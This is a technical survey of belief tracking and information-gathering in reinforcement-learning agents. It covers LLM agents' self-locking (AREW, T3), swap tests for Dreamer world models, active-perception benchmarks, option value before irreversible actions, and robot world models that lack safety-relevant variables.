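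Another test on MediQ replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown", which left the agent with only the initial description of the case.

| | Real replies | "Unknown" replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training raised the score by 19.75 points with real replies and by 25 points without them. The agent got better at answering from the initial description, and the patient's replies affected its score about half as much as before. Belief consistency, which measures how closely the agent keeps to its initial judgement, rose from 78.7 to 92.8.

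Zou and colleagues interpret this as the agent updating its beliefs more stubbornly. But the replies could also matter less because the agent asks worse questions, since even a correct filter leaves the belief unchanged when a reply contains nothing new. A clearer test would be to give the agent the same informative replies before and after training and compare how its beliefs change. The scores also warrant some caution, because the paper's main results list 50.50 for ordinary training on MediQ without explaining the difference from 61.00.

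Language models can also overreact to new data. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) compares the beliefs expressed in models' reasoning with those inferred from the experiments they propose. The two sets of beliefs agreed well, and both showed this overreaction. A tester should therefore check whether a model overreacts or underreacts before choosing a remedy.

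### How each weakness preserves the other

The two-door problem gives a small example of self-locking. At even odds, suppose the agent looks with probability x. After a look, it uses what it saw with probability y and otherwise guesses. Its average return is

x(10y − 1)

Increasing x changes the return at a rate of 10y − 1, and increasing y changes it at a rate of 10x. If y is 0.05, each look lowers the return by 0.5 on average, so training makes the agent look less often. As x falls, the agent also gains less from learning to use what it sees. If it stops looking before y passes 0.1, it gets no more observations to learn from. Replacing its belief updates with an exact filter raises y to 1, which immediately makes each look worth 9 after the penalty.

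Zou and colleagues prove a more general result about two quantities. I is the average increase in the probability of the true state when the agent chooses the questions and an exact filter processes the answers, which is one of the combinations in the swap test. C adds up every increase in the probability that the agent's own belief gives to the true state, and ignores the decreases. When I and C are both low, a training step of size η can improve them by at most

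increase in I ≤ η · αC

increase in C ≤ η · (β₁I + β₂C)

apart from terms that become negligible for small steps. The constants α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the problem. If C is low, the agent's final answer barely depends on what it asked, so the reward gives it little reason to ask better questions. If I is low, the agent receives little evidence from which to learn better updates.

The proof assumes that the hidden state stays fixed, that each question has a definite answer, and that the expected reward depends only on the final probability of the true state. It also assumes that faulty updates do the same average harm whatever the agent asks, and that no single update improves the belief by more than a fixed multiple of C on average. Other conditions limit how much information can become available from any belief the agent can reach, and how sharply beliefs, rewards and gradients can change.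 The equal-harm assumption is doubtful because a confusing answer could easily mislead the agent more than a clear one.

The theorem limits only improvement in I and C, so both can still fall. It guarantees that progress is slow for a certain number of training steps, but not that training stays stuck permanently. It also leaves out any penalty for asking. In the two-door example, such a penalty pushes the agent towards not looking at all.

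### Changing which steps get the credit

Zou and colleagues' remedy, AREW, gives questions and updates their own training signals without changing the final reward. It modifies the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages each decision:

1. Label a question +1 if the reply is informative and −1 if it is not.
2. Label an update +1 if it moves the belief towards the truth and −1 if it moves away. MediQ instead checks whether an informative reply changes the belief at least as much as "Unknown" would.
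3. Increase the advantage of the steps labelled +1 and decrease that of the steps labelled −1, so that the changes within each episode add up to zero.

Labelling the updates requires the true answer during training. A privileged critic also receives this kind of information. The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In FloDial, the agent diagnoses a technical fault by asking yes-or-no questions.

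| Task | Ordinary training | Questions labelled | Questions and updates labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference estimation, two attributes per question | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 |
| Preference estimation, three attributes per question | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 |
| MediQ | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 |

In the three-attribute task, the measure of informative questions rose from 0.049 to 0.834 on a scale from 0 to 1. Labelling only the questions also improved belief tracking, which supports the claim that asking informative questions and tracking beliefs depend on each other.

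The researchers then flipped some labels at random. Flipping half of them removes all the information in the labels, so the theory predicts no benefit, but the three-attribute score was still 30.3. The score was also higher with 20% of labels flipped (65.0) than with 10% (40.0), so scores probably vary considerably between training runs. That 25-point difference is about 40% of the full gain of 62, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

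Adding the labels directly to the reward worked nearly as well when they were correct, scoring 73.67, but the score fell to 32.33 when 20% of the labels were flipped. Zou and colleagues argue that when labels are part of the reward, the agent learns to collect positive ones, including false ones, whereas AREW only moves credit between steps of the same episode.

### Belief traps

In an earlier paper, *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied episodes that stop making progress. They measure the agent's distance from the solution by −ln b(s\*), where b(s\*) is the probability it gives to the true state. They define a belief-trap region as a set of beliefs that the agent never leaves once it enters, and in which this distance no longer falls on average. They prove that such a region exists if, among other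 conditions, the errors in the agent's updates grow at least in proportion to its distance from the solution. In preference estimation, Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters both fitted this pattern.

A trapped episode can also make training discourage good questions. Suppose a question raises the agent's estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, but the agent then asks useless questions until it fails. If training compares the final reward of 0 with the initial estimate of 0.3, it makes the good question less likely. Training can instead stop calculating credit at the point where progress stops, so that the question gets credit for the rise to 0.5.

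The paper's theorem gives a condition under which this reversal must happen, but the condition in effect requires the estimated value to fall by more than 1 during the useless stretch, which is impossible if the value is a probability of success. The measurements are better evidence. In failed episodes of two tasks, the advantages of early steps drifted downwards, and ending the episodes sooner reduced the drift.

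The method, called T3, ends a training episode when it detects a lack of progress. In a number-guessing game, it stops when a guess contradicts earlier feedback. In a task about identifying hidden circuits, it stops after three questions in a row that rule out no candidates. In puzzles that the agent solves by asking yes-or-no questions, T3 stops after five replies of "unknown" in a row.

Zou and colleagues tested T3 on five tasks with three training algorithms. The largest gains were 16.2 points with PPO, 30.1 with GRPO and 41.0 with GSPO, and 14 of the 18 results improved more than marginally. T3 also reduced the text the agents generated during training by up to 34%.

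Some of T3's benefit comes from shorter episodes. In the circuit task, T3 raised the PPO score from 61.67 to 77.83. Ending episodes at random instead, with a probability of 0.1 at each step, raised the PPO score to 69.00, almost half of that gain. With a probability of 0.5, the score fell to 13.17.

T3 does not show which part of the agent is at fault, because progress can stop either when the agent asks useless questions or when it ignores useful answers. The rule for the guessing game can even penalise good information-seeking, since a guess that cannot be right sometimes rules out more candidates than one that could be right.

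### What carries over to Dreamer

These language-model agents learn from real outcomes both what to ask and how to update their beliefs. In Dreamer, the world model learns to update its belief by predicting observations and rewards, while the actor learns from imagined outcomes. The belief updates can therefore improve even when the actor makes no use of them, so the theorem does not apply directly.

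The data could still cause a similar lock. An agent that rarely looks collects few examples of what looking reveals, so its world model learns little about looking. If the model then loses the result of an imagined look, the actor gets no credit for looking and keeps avoiding it. This is an inference from how Dreamer learns, not a measured result.

Agents without written beliefs can have the same problem. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes it in agents that adapt to new tasks, such as a robot that must find ingredients before it can cook. The robot cannot learn to cook until it has found the ingredients, but it cannot tell which discoveries are useful until it can cook with them. The paper's method, DREAM (unrelated to Dreamer), trains exploration and the use of information on separate objectives, and it needs a label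 that identifies each training task. In a simple example, DREAM reduces the experience needed by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

One could attach AREW's labels to imagined looks, but they would help only if the world model kept the information those looks revealed. Otherwise, the labels would train the actor to give up reward for information it could not use. T3 would probably help less, because Dreamer's imagined rollouts already end after about fifteen steps.

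### A swap test for an RSSM

Dreamer's actor reads the memory h and the latent z, so a tester cannot give it the number 0.80 directly but can transplant a state from another episode. Suppose the filter multiplies the log odds by 2.5, so that it returns 0.97 when the evidence supports 0.80. It then returns 0.80 when the evidence supports only about 0.63. The tester can find an episode where the filter returns 0.80 by checking how often the model predicts that a look would show the prize on the left. The tester then copies h and z from that episode into the one where the evidence supports 0.80 and checks whether the actor now looks. The two episodes should otherwise match, because h and z also encode the agent's position and surroundings.

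A fuller test is to freeze the world model and train new actors of the same size, varying their inputs and the source of their training outcomes.

| The actor reads | Trained on imagined outcomes | Trained on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The RSSM's state | The original design | Shows whether the state contains enough information |
| The exact belief | Shows whether imagination rewards looking | Shows the best return the training method can reach |

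In imagination, the actor that reads the exact belief would get it from an exact filter run on the decoded imagined observations. If training on real outcomes makes an actor that reads the RSSM's state start to look, the state contained enough information and the imagined training was at fault. If an actor looks only when it reads the exact belief, the RSSM's filter had lost information or stored it in a form that the actor could not use. If none of the actors look, the training data may contain too few looks, so the tester should force some and repeat the test.

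The source of the outcomes used to train the actor matters because an actor can learn a bad rule from a world model's imagined outcomes even when the model's filter is calibrated. In the leaked-state example, the actor learns in imagination to open a door at once and then earns 0 in the real environment. If we swapped only the filter and the action rule, we would conclude that the rule was at fault. Training the actor on real outcomes with the same filter raises the return to 9, which shows that the error came from the imagined outcomes.

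A general literature search, not specific to Dreamer, found no published experiment of this kind on an RSSM. Two related studies test parts of it. Kwon and colleagues removed both the obstacles' coordinates and the rules that used them from their simulated car, so their test does not separate the belief from the choice of action. In Memory Maze, Li, Tian and colleagues let the reward head read the agent's record of objects without changing the record, so the gain came from imagination and not from a better record. They did not measure whether the agents also searched more.

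## Active-perception tasks and what their scores show

The swap test needs a task in which an agent benefits from looking. Roboticists call such tasks active perception, which means acting to sense better. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term both for moving a sensor and for changing the world to reveal something, such as opening a drawer to see inside.

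### Guessing at every step

Schneider, Duret and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile MNIST*, provide 19 simulated tasks. Eleven of them form the Active Perception Gym:

- In four tasks, the agent names what an image shows, but sees it only through a small window that it can move for 16 steps.
- In two tasks, it uses the same kind of window to find where in an image a given patch comes from.
- In five tasks, it works out its own position. In one of these, LightDark, position readings are accurate only near a light. In the others, the agent measures its distance to the walls of a maze or a set of rooms.

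The other eight form the Tactile MNIST suite, in which the agent sees nothing and explores objects with a touch sensor. At every step of every task, the agent moves its sensor and also guesses the hidden quantity. Its reward is

rₜ = −0.001‖aₜ‖² − ℓ(yₜ\*, yₜ)

where aₜ is the movement, yₜ the guess, yₜ\* the truth and ℓ the loss for a wrong guess. Some tasks use ‖aₜ‖ instead of its square, and the position tasks add a constant. When the agent has to choose among categories, ℓ is the log score.

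Sensing carries little penalty, since movement is penalized by at most 0.006 per step, while guessing blindly among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3. The agent can't stop early and answer, so these tasks measure how well it chooses where to sense, but not how well it chooses when to stop.

The main agent tested on these tasks comes from *APPLE* (Schneider, de Farias and colleagues, 2025). A transformer reads all past observations and outputs both a movement and a guess. The agent learns its movements by reinforcement learning and its guesses directly from the true answers, so the guesses can improve even while the movements are poor. This removes one cause of information self-locking. The critic recalculates old rewards with the current guesses, so the value of a touch depends on how well the agent can now use it.

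### Trained, random and blind agents

The table compares the best trained agent on tasks from the Tactile MNIST suite with a random-sensing baseline, which uses the same transformer but moves the sensor at random. Training lasted 5 million steps except where stated.

| Task | Hidden quantity | Steps per episode | Best trained agent | Random sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starstruck | Number of stars (1 to 3) among other shapes | 32 | 35% correct | 37% correct |
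| Toolbox | Position and angle of a wrench | 64 | 3.6 cm, 74° off | 4.4 cm, 89° off |
| Toolbox, 10 million steps | The same | 64 | 1.6 cm, 20° off | No improvement |
| ABCCenterOfMass | Centre of mass of an industrial part | 32 | 1.1 cm off | 1.4 cm off |
| TactileMNISTVolume | Volume of a digit model | 32 | 1.0 cm³ off | 1.3 cm³ off |
| ABCVolume | Volume of an industrial part | 32 | 9.0 cm³ off | 9.1 cm³ off |

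The volume error for the digits is averaged over the whole episode, and the other figures are for the last step. LightDark and the easiest image tasks are nearly solved, but in the hardest image tasks the best agent barely beats random sensing.

Schneider and colleagues also scale the loss so that blind guessing scores 1. In ABCCenterOfMass, touching at random scores 0.66 and the best trained agent scores 0.54. Touching at random therefore provides about three quarters of the trained agent's improvement over blind guessing, and choosing where to touch provides the rest. Comparing the trained agent only with blind guessing would greatly overstate how much its choice of touches helps.

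If an agent scores the same as random sensing in Starstruck, it may be searching badly, forgetting where it has been, or miscounting, and the score does not show which. A tester could replay a systematic scan to the same transformer, as in the swap test. If the count became accurate, the search was at fault.

A poor score is weak evidence of a faulty belief, because scores can depend heavily on training details. On Toolbox, an agent halfway through the 10-million-step run had errors of 2.4 cm and 26°, while the same method finished the 5-million-step run with errors of 3.8 cm and 85°, close to the 90° average for random guesses at the angle. Both agents had the same amount of experience, but the learning rate and number of updates followed schedules tied to the planned length of the run. The schedules alone determined whether the agent learned anything useful about the angle.

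The suite also includes 153,600 touches that a real robot recorded on 3D-printed digits. An agent trained on one kind of simulated touch image identified 84.4% of simulated digits but only 11.9% of real ones, where chance is 10%. More realistic training images, together with processing that made the real images resemble them, raised accuracy on real digits to 67.0%. These recordings can be used to test the beliefs of a filter whose observation model is wrong. A well-calibrated agent would become less certain as its accuracy fell.

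### Being right and being certain

A reward for gathering information can depend on whether the agent's guess is right or on how certain the agent is. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) relates these two kinds of reward. A prediction reward gives the agent 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An entropy reward is −H(b), where H(b) = −Σᵢ bᵢ ln bᵢ is the entropy of the agent's belief b, so this reward is highest when the agent is certain.

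Calculating the entropy reward correctly requires the environment's true probabilities, while a prediction reward needs only examples with known answers. Satsangi and colleagues prove that, after a constant shift, the two rewards differ by at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1 for n possible answers. This bound is 0.31 for two answers and 1.46 for ten, which is loose because the entropy itself is at most 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten.

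The proof assumes that b is the correct belief. With a learned filter, the two rewards can be completely different, because the entropy reward is calculated without comparing the belief with the truth. The table gives the average rewards when the evidence supports 0.80.

| Filter returns | Entropy reward | Prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.97 | −0.13 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |

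The overconfident filter gets the highest entropy reward without learning anything more. It gets the same prediction reward as the correct filter. Rewarding the log probability of the truth (the log score with its sign reversed) would penalise it.

This can also change where the agent looks. Suppose the agent can either listen to a sound that is 85% reliable, which its filter interprets correctly, or watch a meaningless flicker, which its filter treats as 99% reliable. The flicker appears to reduce entropy by 0.64 nats and the sound by 0.27, so an entropy reward trains the agent to watch the flicker. A prediction reward is 0.50 for watching the flicker and 0.85 for listening to the sound, so it favors listening.

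Prediction rewards give no immediate credit for evidence that leaves the chance of a correct guess unchanged. After one 85% reliable sound, a second leaves that chance at 85%, although it reduces entropy by a further 0.15 nats. A reward based on log probability does credit this reduction. But either reward protects against overconfidence only if guesses are scored against real answers. In a Dreamer agent's imagination, the world model would supply the answers too. If it gives the left door a probability of 0.97, the prize is there in 97% of its rollouts, so the agent's overconfident guesses seem right.

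The published scores for the Active Perception Gym can also hide overconfidence, although the agents train on the log score. To combine tasks, Schneider and colleagues cap each episode's average loss at 1, the score for blind guessing; lower is better. Suppose an agent holds the same belief throughout a two-answer episode, and the evidence supports a probability of 0.80 for one answer. Without the cap, a filter that returns 0.80 scores 0.72 on average, and one that returns 0.97 scores 1.05. With the cap, the overconfident filter scores better, 0.24 against 0.46, because the cap removes most of the penalty for being confidently wrong.

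Another recorded measure, the average probability given to the right answer, has the same problem, since it is higher for the overconfident filter (0.78) than for the correct one (0.68). A tester should use the uncapped log score and a reliability curve instead. These work for the tasks with categories, where the agent outputs a probability for each answer. For positions and volumes, the agent outputs a single estimate, which doesn't show how confident it is.

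### Searching with a robot arm

Hu and colleagues test information-gathering as part of a larger job in eight manipulation tasks. During training, their method, asymmetric advantage-weighted regression (AAWR), gives the critic extra sensors that the policy never receives.

| Task | Hidden quantity | What the policy receives | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage Pick (simulated) | Position of a barely visible marble | Side camera | 1 for lifting the marble |
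| Fully Observed Pick (simulated) | None, the block is in plain view | Side camera | 1 for lifting the block |
| Active Perception Koch (simulated) | Position of a cube | Last three frames from a narrow wrist camera | 1 for lifting the cube |
| Blind Pick (real) | Current position of a sweet | Joint positions and where the sweet started | Closeness, grasping and lifting |
| Bookshelf-P, Bookshelf-D, Shelf-Cabinet and Complex (real) | Position of a toy among clutter | Wrist camera, recent gripper positions and a map of where the camera has pointed | Getting the toy into good view |

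Looking takes time in all of these tasks but has no separate penalty. The simulated tasks are a better test of whether an agent values information than the four toy searches, which reward the view itself. In the simulated tasks, looking earns nothing unless it leads to a successful grasp.

In Active Perception Koch, AAWR learned to scan the table and succeeded in about 100% of trials. A policy trained to copy a teacher that had access to the cube's position stopped improving at 80%. Like other policies trained this way, it never learned to search, so it headed for the middle of the table and missed cubes in the corners.

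In Blind Pick, AAWR lifted the sweet in 89% of trials, compared with 55% for the same method without extra sensors (AWR) and 41% for imitating successful demonstrations. The paper reports 40 trials per method, but several of its percentages are impossible with 40 trials, so the margin of error is unclear.

In the toy searches, the trained policy looks for the toy and then hands control to π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, which grasps it. The search score gives a third of its points each for spotting the toy, approaching it and keeping it in view. These are averages over the four tasks:

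| Method | Search score (out of 100) | Toy grasped | Steps to find and approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAWR | 81 | 45% | 38 |
| AWR, no extra sensors | 57 | 17% | 42 |
| Imitation of successful demonstrations | 34 | 17% | 77 |
| Fixed route past every hiding place | 73 | 35% | 173 |
| π₀ alone | 29 | 20% | 256 |

The fixed route is the most informative baseline because it doesn't depend on any belief. It had a higher search score than AAWR in two tasks and more successful grasps in one. AAWR's clear advantage is speed, so a benchmark that ignored time would hardly distinguish a good search from one that follows a fixed route.

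AAWR's success rate also depended on its training data. In Complex, it was 20% with 195 demonstrations of mixed quality and 50% with 50 expert ones. Some of AAWR's gain is unrelated to hidden state. It beat the other methods by a factor of roughly two to three even in Fully Observed Pick, perhaps because its critic didn't have to learn to find the block in an image.

### Why an ordinary critic misjudges a look

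AAWR trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those that turned out better than usual. Let s be the true state or the extra sensor readings, and m the agent's own summary of its history. The policy π maximises

E[ exp( A(s, m, a)/β ) · ln π(a | m) ], with A(s, m, a) = Q(s, m, a) − V(s, m)

The advantage A is how much better action a is than the average action in that situation, and β sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. The critic takes both s and m as input, as Scaffolder's does.

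An ordinary critic takes only the summary m as input. It estimates an action's value as the next reward plus its own estimate for the next summary, which causes errors when the summary leaves something out. Suppose an agent that remembers only its current image can either turn around to look for the prize or walk into a dead end. Halfway through either, it sees the same blank wall. Continuing the turn leads to a return of 9, and the dead end leads to 0. If both are equally common in the data, the critic gives the blank wall a value of 4.5, so it rates starting the turn no higher than walking into the dead end. A critic that also receives the agent's true position assigns 9 halfway through the turn and 0 halfway into the dead end.

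A summary that records everything relevant would prevent this error. For a Dreamer agent, extra sensors should therefore help the critic most when the memory has lost relevant information, though they can also make learning easier when it hasn't.

The published objective doesn't solve the problem Hu and colleagues state, which is to find the best policy that reads only m, subject to a limit on how far the policy can change. Their proof finds the best policy that can see s, then fits the closest policy that can't. Solving the stated problem directly gives the weight exp(E[A | m]/β), which averages the advantage over the possible hidden states before taking the exponential.

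The difference matters in the two-door task. Suppose each door is equally likely to be right, and the data contains equal numbers of agents opening left, opening right and looking first. The average return is 3, so a lucky guess has an advantage of +7, an unlucky one −13, and a look +6. With β = 1, the published weights average 548 for each door and 403 for looking. After one update, the policy looks only 27% of the time, because the critic credits lucky guesses as skill. Averaging each choice's advantage before computing its weight raises this to more than 99.9%. The published weights favour looking over either door only if β is above about 1.4.

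AAWR did learn to search in the robot experiments, so this calculation does not invalidate those results. A blind grasp may succeed too rarely for lucky guesses to dominate. But anyone testing AAWR on a task with few possible answers should check for this bias.

### Dreamer-type agents

The agents tested in *Tactile MNIST* and the AAWR experiments have no Dreamer-type world model. The clearest evidence for a Dreamer-type agent comes from Scaffolder, which also learns from extra sensors. Hu and colleagues report that it learned to search by touch in a spiral and to move a wrist camera to find objects outside the camera's view. In blind picking, Scaffolder's predictions of the robot's returns were mostly more accurate than those from a model and critic without extra sensors, so its actor had a better training signal.

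High scores on the ten tasks don't always come from gathering information. A simulated runner that couldn't see hurdles learned a run-and-jump gait that worked wherever they were. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the runner didn't need to locate the hurdles, so its score doesn't measure information-seeking. In blind picking, part of the reward depends on the distance between the gripper and the block. The agent can earn some reward before it touches anything, so its return doesn't isolate the value of the search.

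### A test that can expose belief error

A test of whether an agent's belief makes it look too little or too much needs four features:

- **A costly look.** The penalty must be high enough that skipping the look is sometimes correct, and the tester should vary it. At the two doors, raising it from 1 to 3 should lower the belief at which the agent stops looking from 0.95 to 0.85.
- **A known correct stopping point.** With 85% reliable looks, for example, it is a lead of two. Without such a standard, a tester can't tell how many looks are too many.
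- **A clue that must be remembered.** The agent receives strong evidence early and chooses later, with nothing in the current image to remind it.
- **A record of the belief at every step.** This should contain probabilities, which the tester can compare with an exact filter's just before each decision to look or stop.

| Test bed | Costly look | Known stopping point | Clue to remember | Belief at every step |
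|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Perception Gym and Tactile MNIST, categories | Almost free | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, positions and volumes | Almost free | No | Yes | Single estimate only |
| The eight manipulation tasks | Time only | No | In some tasks | No |
| Scaffolder's blind picking | Time only | No | Yes | No |

CircleSquare, one of the easiest tasks, could be adapted to have all four. The agent moves a 5 × 5-pixel window over an image to find out whether it contains a circle or a square. There are only 1,568 possible images, so a tester can run an exact filter by eliminating those that don't match what the agent has seen. If the images are equally likely, the correct belief is the share of the remaining images that show a circle.

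The tester would add an action that gives an answer and ends the episode. The reward would be +10 for a right answer, −10 for a wrong one, and −0.5 for each move. If finding the shape takes six moves on average, searching earns an average of 7 and guessing immediately earns an average of 0. The agent should stop as soon as the exact belief reaches certainty. To test memory, the tester can move the window away from the shape and delay the answer by ten steps. The tester should also run random movement and a fixed scan as baselines, since a good score means little if either does as well.

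## Irreversible actions and hidden variables the model lacks

In the active-perception tasks, a wrong guess or a failed grasp loses some reward, and then the next episode begins. But some actions can't be undone, such as burning a pan of wax or emptying a bottle onto the floor. An agent can gain from waiting before such an action, even if it does nothing else in the meantime, because it may learn something while it still has a choice. The expected gain from keeping the choice open is called option value.

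### Building on wild land

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, studied choices such as whether to build on a tract of wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in two periods. The owner can build now, later or never, but building is permanent. Between the periods the owner learns θ, which settles what the land will be worth if built on, B(1, θ), and if left wild, B(0, θ). If the owner has not yet built, the option value is

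E[ max( B(0, θ), B(1, θ) ) ] − max( E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)] )

The left-hand term is the average benefit of deciding after learning θ, and the right-hand term is the benefit of deciding now based on averages. The difference has the same form as the value of a look, so it too is never negative. It does not depend on risk aversion. Arrow and Fisher called it quasi-option value, a name the OECD also uses, to distinguish it from an older concept that does.

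Fisher explains that postponing is valuable only because the owner learns while waiting and can still act on what they learn. Fisher also admits to having replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages, as cost-benefit analysts have long done, which leaves out the option value. The case for delay is clearest for all-or-nothing choices and does not always hold when the owner can choose how much to build.

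### How sure to be before acting

Suppose a permanent act pays +10 if the hidden state is harmless and −L if it is not. Declining pays 0. Waiting costs 1 and reveals the state, and the agent then acts only if the state is harmless. If p is the probability that it is harmless, the average returns are:

Act now: 10p − L(1 − p)

Wait: 10p − 1

Decline: 0

Acting now is better than waiting when L(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently when p > 1 − 1/L. This threshold is 0.90 for L = 10 and 0.99 for L = 100. When p is below 0.10, the agent's best choice is to decline immediately.

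| L | Evidence supports | Filter returns | The agent | It earns | The best plan earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.97 | acts | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.97 | waits | 7 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.995 | acts | −12 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.992 | acts | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.80 | waits | 8.95 | 9.45 |

A larger possible loss L protects the agent against moderate overconfidence because it raises the threshold for acting. If the filter returns 0.97, the agent acts when L is 10 but not when L is 100. But once the filter's belief passes the threshold, the agent loses L(1 − p) − 1 on average compared with waiting. At L = 100 and a correct belief of p = 0.80, it expects to earn 9.45 but loses 12 on average. A needless wait or look loses at most 1.

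High stakes also make the damaging errors harder to find. When the evidence supports a belief of 0.98, a belief only 0.012 too high is enough to make the agent act wrongly. Measuring a frequency near 0.99 with a standard error of 0.002 takes about 2,500 episodes. In the meantime, the agent would succeed 49 times for every failure, which would be reassuring.

### Having no variable at all

An agent whose filter returns 0.995 has a wrong belief about whether the act is harmless, but another agent may have no belief about it at all, like the model with no variable for the prize's position. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, describe this as the difference between known and unknown unknowns. In classical control, a designer lists the state variables, so the system can at least be uncertain about the ones it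 cannot see. A world model learns its variables from observations and may never form one for a quantity they don't show.

The table compares four agents when the act is harmful in 20% of cases.

| What the model contains | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A correct belief of 0.80 | waits, earns 7 | waits, earns 7 |
| A sharp, wrong belief of 0.995 | acts, earns 6 | acts, earns −12 |
| No variable, but the correct average payoff | acts, earns 6 | declines, earns 0 |
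| No variable, and no harm in its data | acts, earns 6 | acts, earns −12 |

An agent whose model lacks the variable would predict the same payoff whatever it saw while waiting, so waiting appears to have only a downside. When L is 100, the agent that knows only the average payoff declines every time and gives up 7 per episode, because it does not know that it could find out the variable's value. More data of the same kind does not help, since the model can account for each harmful outcome as chance.

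An overconfident agent behaves identically here to one that has never encountered harm and so lacks the variable that predicts it. A tester can tell them apart by making each agent wait and showing it the hidden state before it acts. The overconfident agent then declines to act in the harmful cases, while the other agent acts as before.

Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, distinguishes the value of realising that a state is possible from the value of learning whether it is the real one. In an example with two equally likely states, a decision-maker chooses what to receive in each state. Let y\* be the most it can get in one state by giving up everything in the other, and ȳ the most it can guarantee in both. If it is unaware of one state, it earns y\*/2 on average. If it is aware of both, it earns ȳ, and if it also knows which one is real, it earns y\*.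 Awareness is therefore worth ȳ − y\*/2 and information is worth y\* − ȳ, which add up to y\*/2.

For the permanent act, too, awareness of the harm and information about it have separate values. With L = 100, an unaware agent earns −12. An aware agent declines and earns 0, and free information would add another 8. With L = 10, an aware agent would still act, so awareness alone is worth nothing. It helps only by giving the agent a reason to wait for information, which is worth 2.

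*The value of information under unawareness* (Galanis, 2015) shows that information can have negative value for an agent that is unaware of some events, because the agent may misread what it learns. The standard theory excludes such cases because, as *MDPs with Unawareness* (2010) points out, it assumes that the decision-maker knows every state and action.

### Melting wax and pouring rice

Kim and colleagues studied the problem on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax passes 72°C. They trained a Dreamer-type RSSM on 180 recorded lifts, then used its simulated rollouts to train a safety filter, a controller that takes over from the robot's ordinary policy when it predicts harm. Despite its name, the safety filter does not update a belief.

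With colour images only, the safety filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With infrared images as well, it lifted the pan every time. The colour-only filter took over earlier, at an average infrared brightness of 0.59, compared with 0.70 for the filter with infrared, where anything above 0.75 counts as overheated. But the action it then chose usually left the pan on the hotplate. In one imagined rollout of a lift that was safe in reality, the colour-only model predicted overheating, so it had not learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger.

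In the other task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and a spill of more than five grains counts as a failure. The researchers trained a different kind of world model on 650 recorded movements, half of them with an empty bottle. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and no safety override. The colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the action chunks (short sequences of movements) that caused a spill. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

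Some of this optimism is unavoidable, because a camera cannot show whether the bottle is full. But half the training bottles were full, so a calibrated model should have put the chance of a spill from a steep tilt closer to one half. Uncertainty about when the rice would start to fall could explain part of the remaining difference. The trials therefore suggest overconfidence but do not measure it against an exact filter.

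In a simulated version of the wax task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but colour images don't show that it has overheated until it leaves. The safety policy trained on both colour and infrared images drove out of the zone in time. The policy trained only on colour images stopped inside, where the vehicle overheated without any colour image showing it. Training had rewarded this policy for avoiding visible evidence of harm, and an agent trained this way can assign a negative value to looking.

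### Two diagnostics

Kim and colleagues propose two tests that don't require running the robot. The first estimates how much an observation X reveals about the current safety label Y, which is either safe or unsafe:

I(Y; X) ≥ H(Y) − E[ −ln Q(Y | X) ]

I is the mutual information, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and Q is the probability given by a simple probe on the encoded observation. Dividing by H(Y) gives a score from 0, where the observation provides no information about the label, to 1, where it fully determines the label.

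| | Colour images | Other sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax: normalised mutual information | 0.221 | 0.801 (infrared) | 0.853 |
| Wax: accuracy of the probe | 87.0% | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| Rice: normalised mutual information | 0.962 | 0.221 (touch) | 0.968 |

Accuracy makes the colour images look nearly as good as the infrared ones in the wax task, because the pan is usually safe and a probe can score well by mostly answering "safe". Mutual information shows the gap much more clearly, but it does not reveal the problem with the rice, because a camera can see a spill once it has happened.

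The score covers only the information in the observation, not in the model's memory. An RSSM could in principle estimate the temperature from how long the pan has been on the hotplate, even if no single image reveals it. A low score is therefore a warning, and the tester still has to check whether the model's memory supplies the missing information.

The second diagnostic tests prediction. The tester gives the model three steps of a recorded episode, has it predict the next 16 without new observations, and compares its safety predictions with what happened. In the wax task, the colour-only model was right 83% of the time and the model with infrared 98%. In the rice task, both were right about 98% of the time, but when they disagreed, the colour-only model was right in only 25% of cases. It failed in situations where the contents of the bottle mattered, which were too rare to have much effect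 on the overall score.

### Remedies and what they cost

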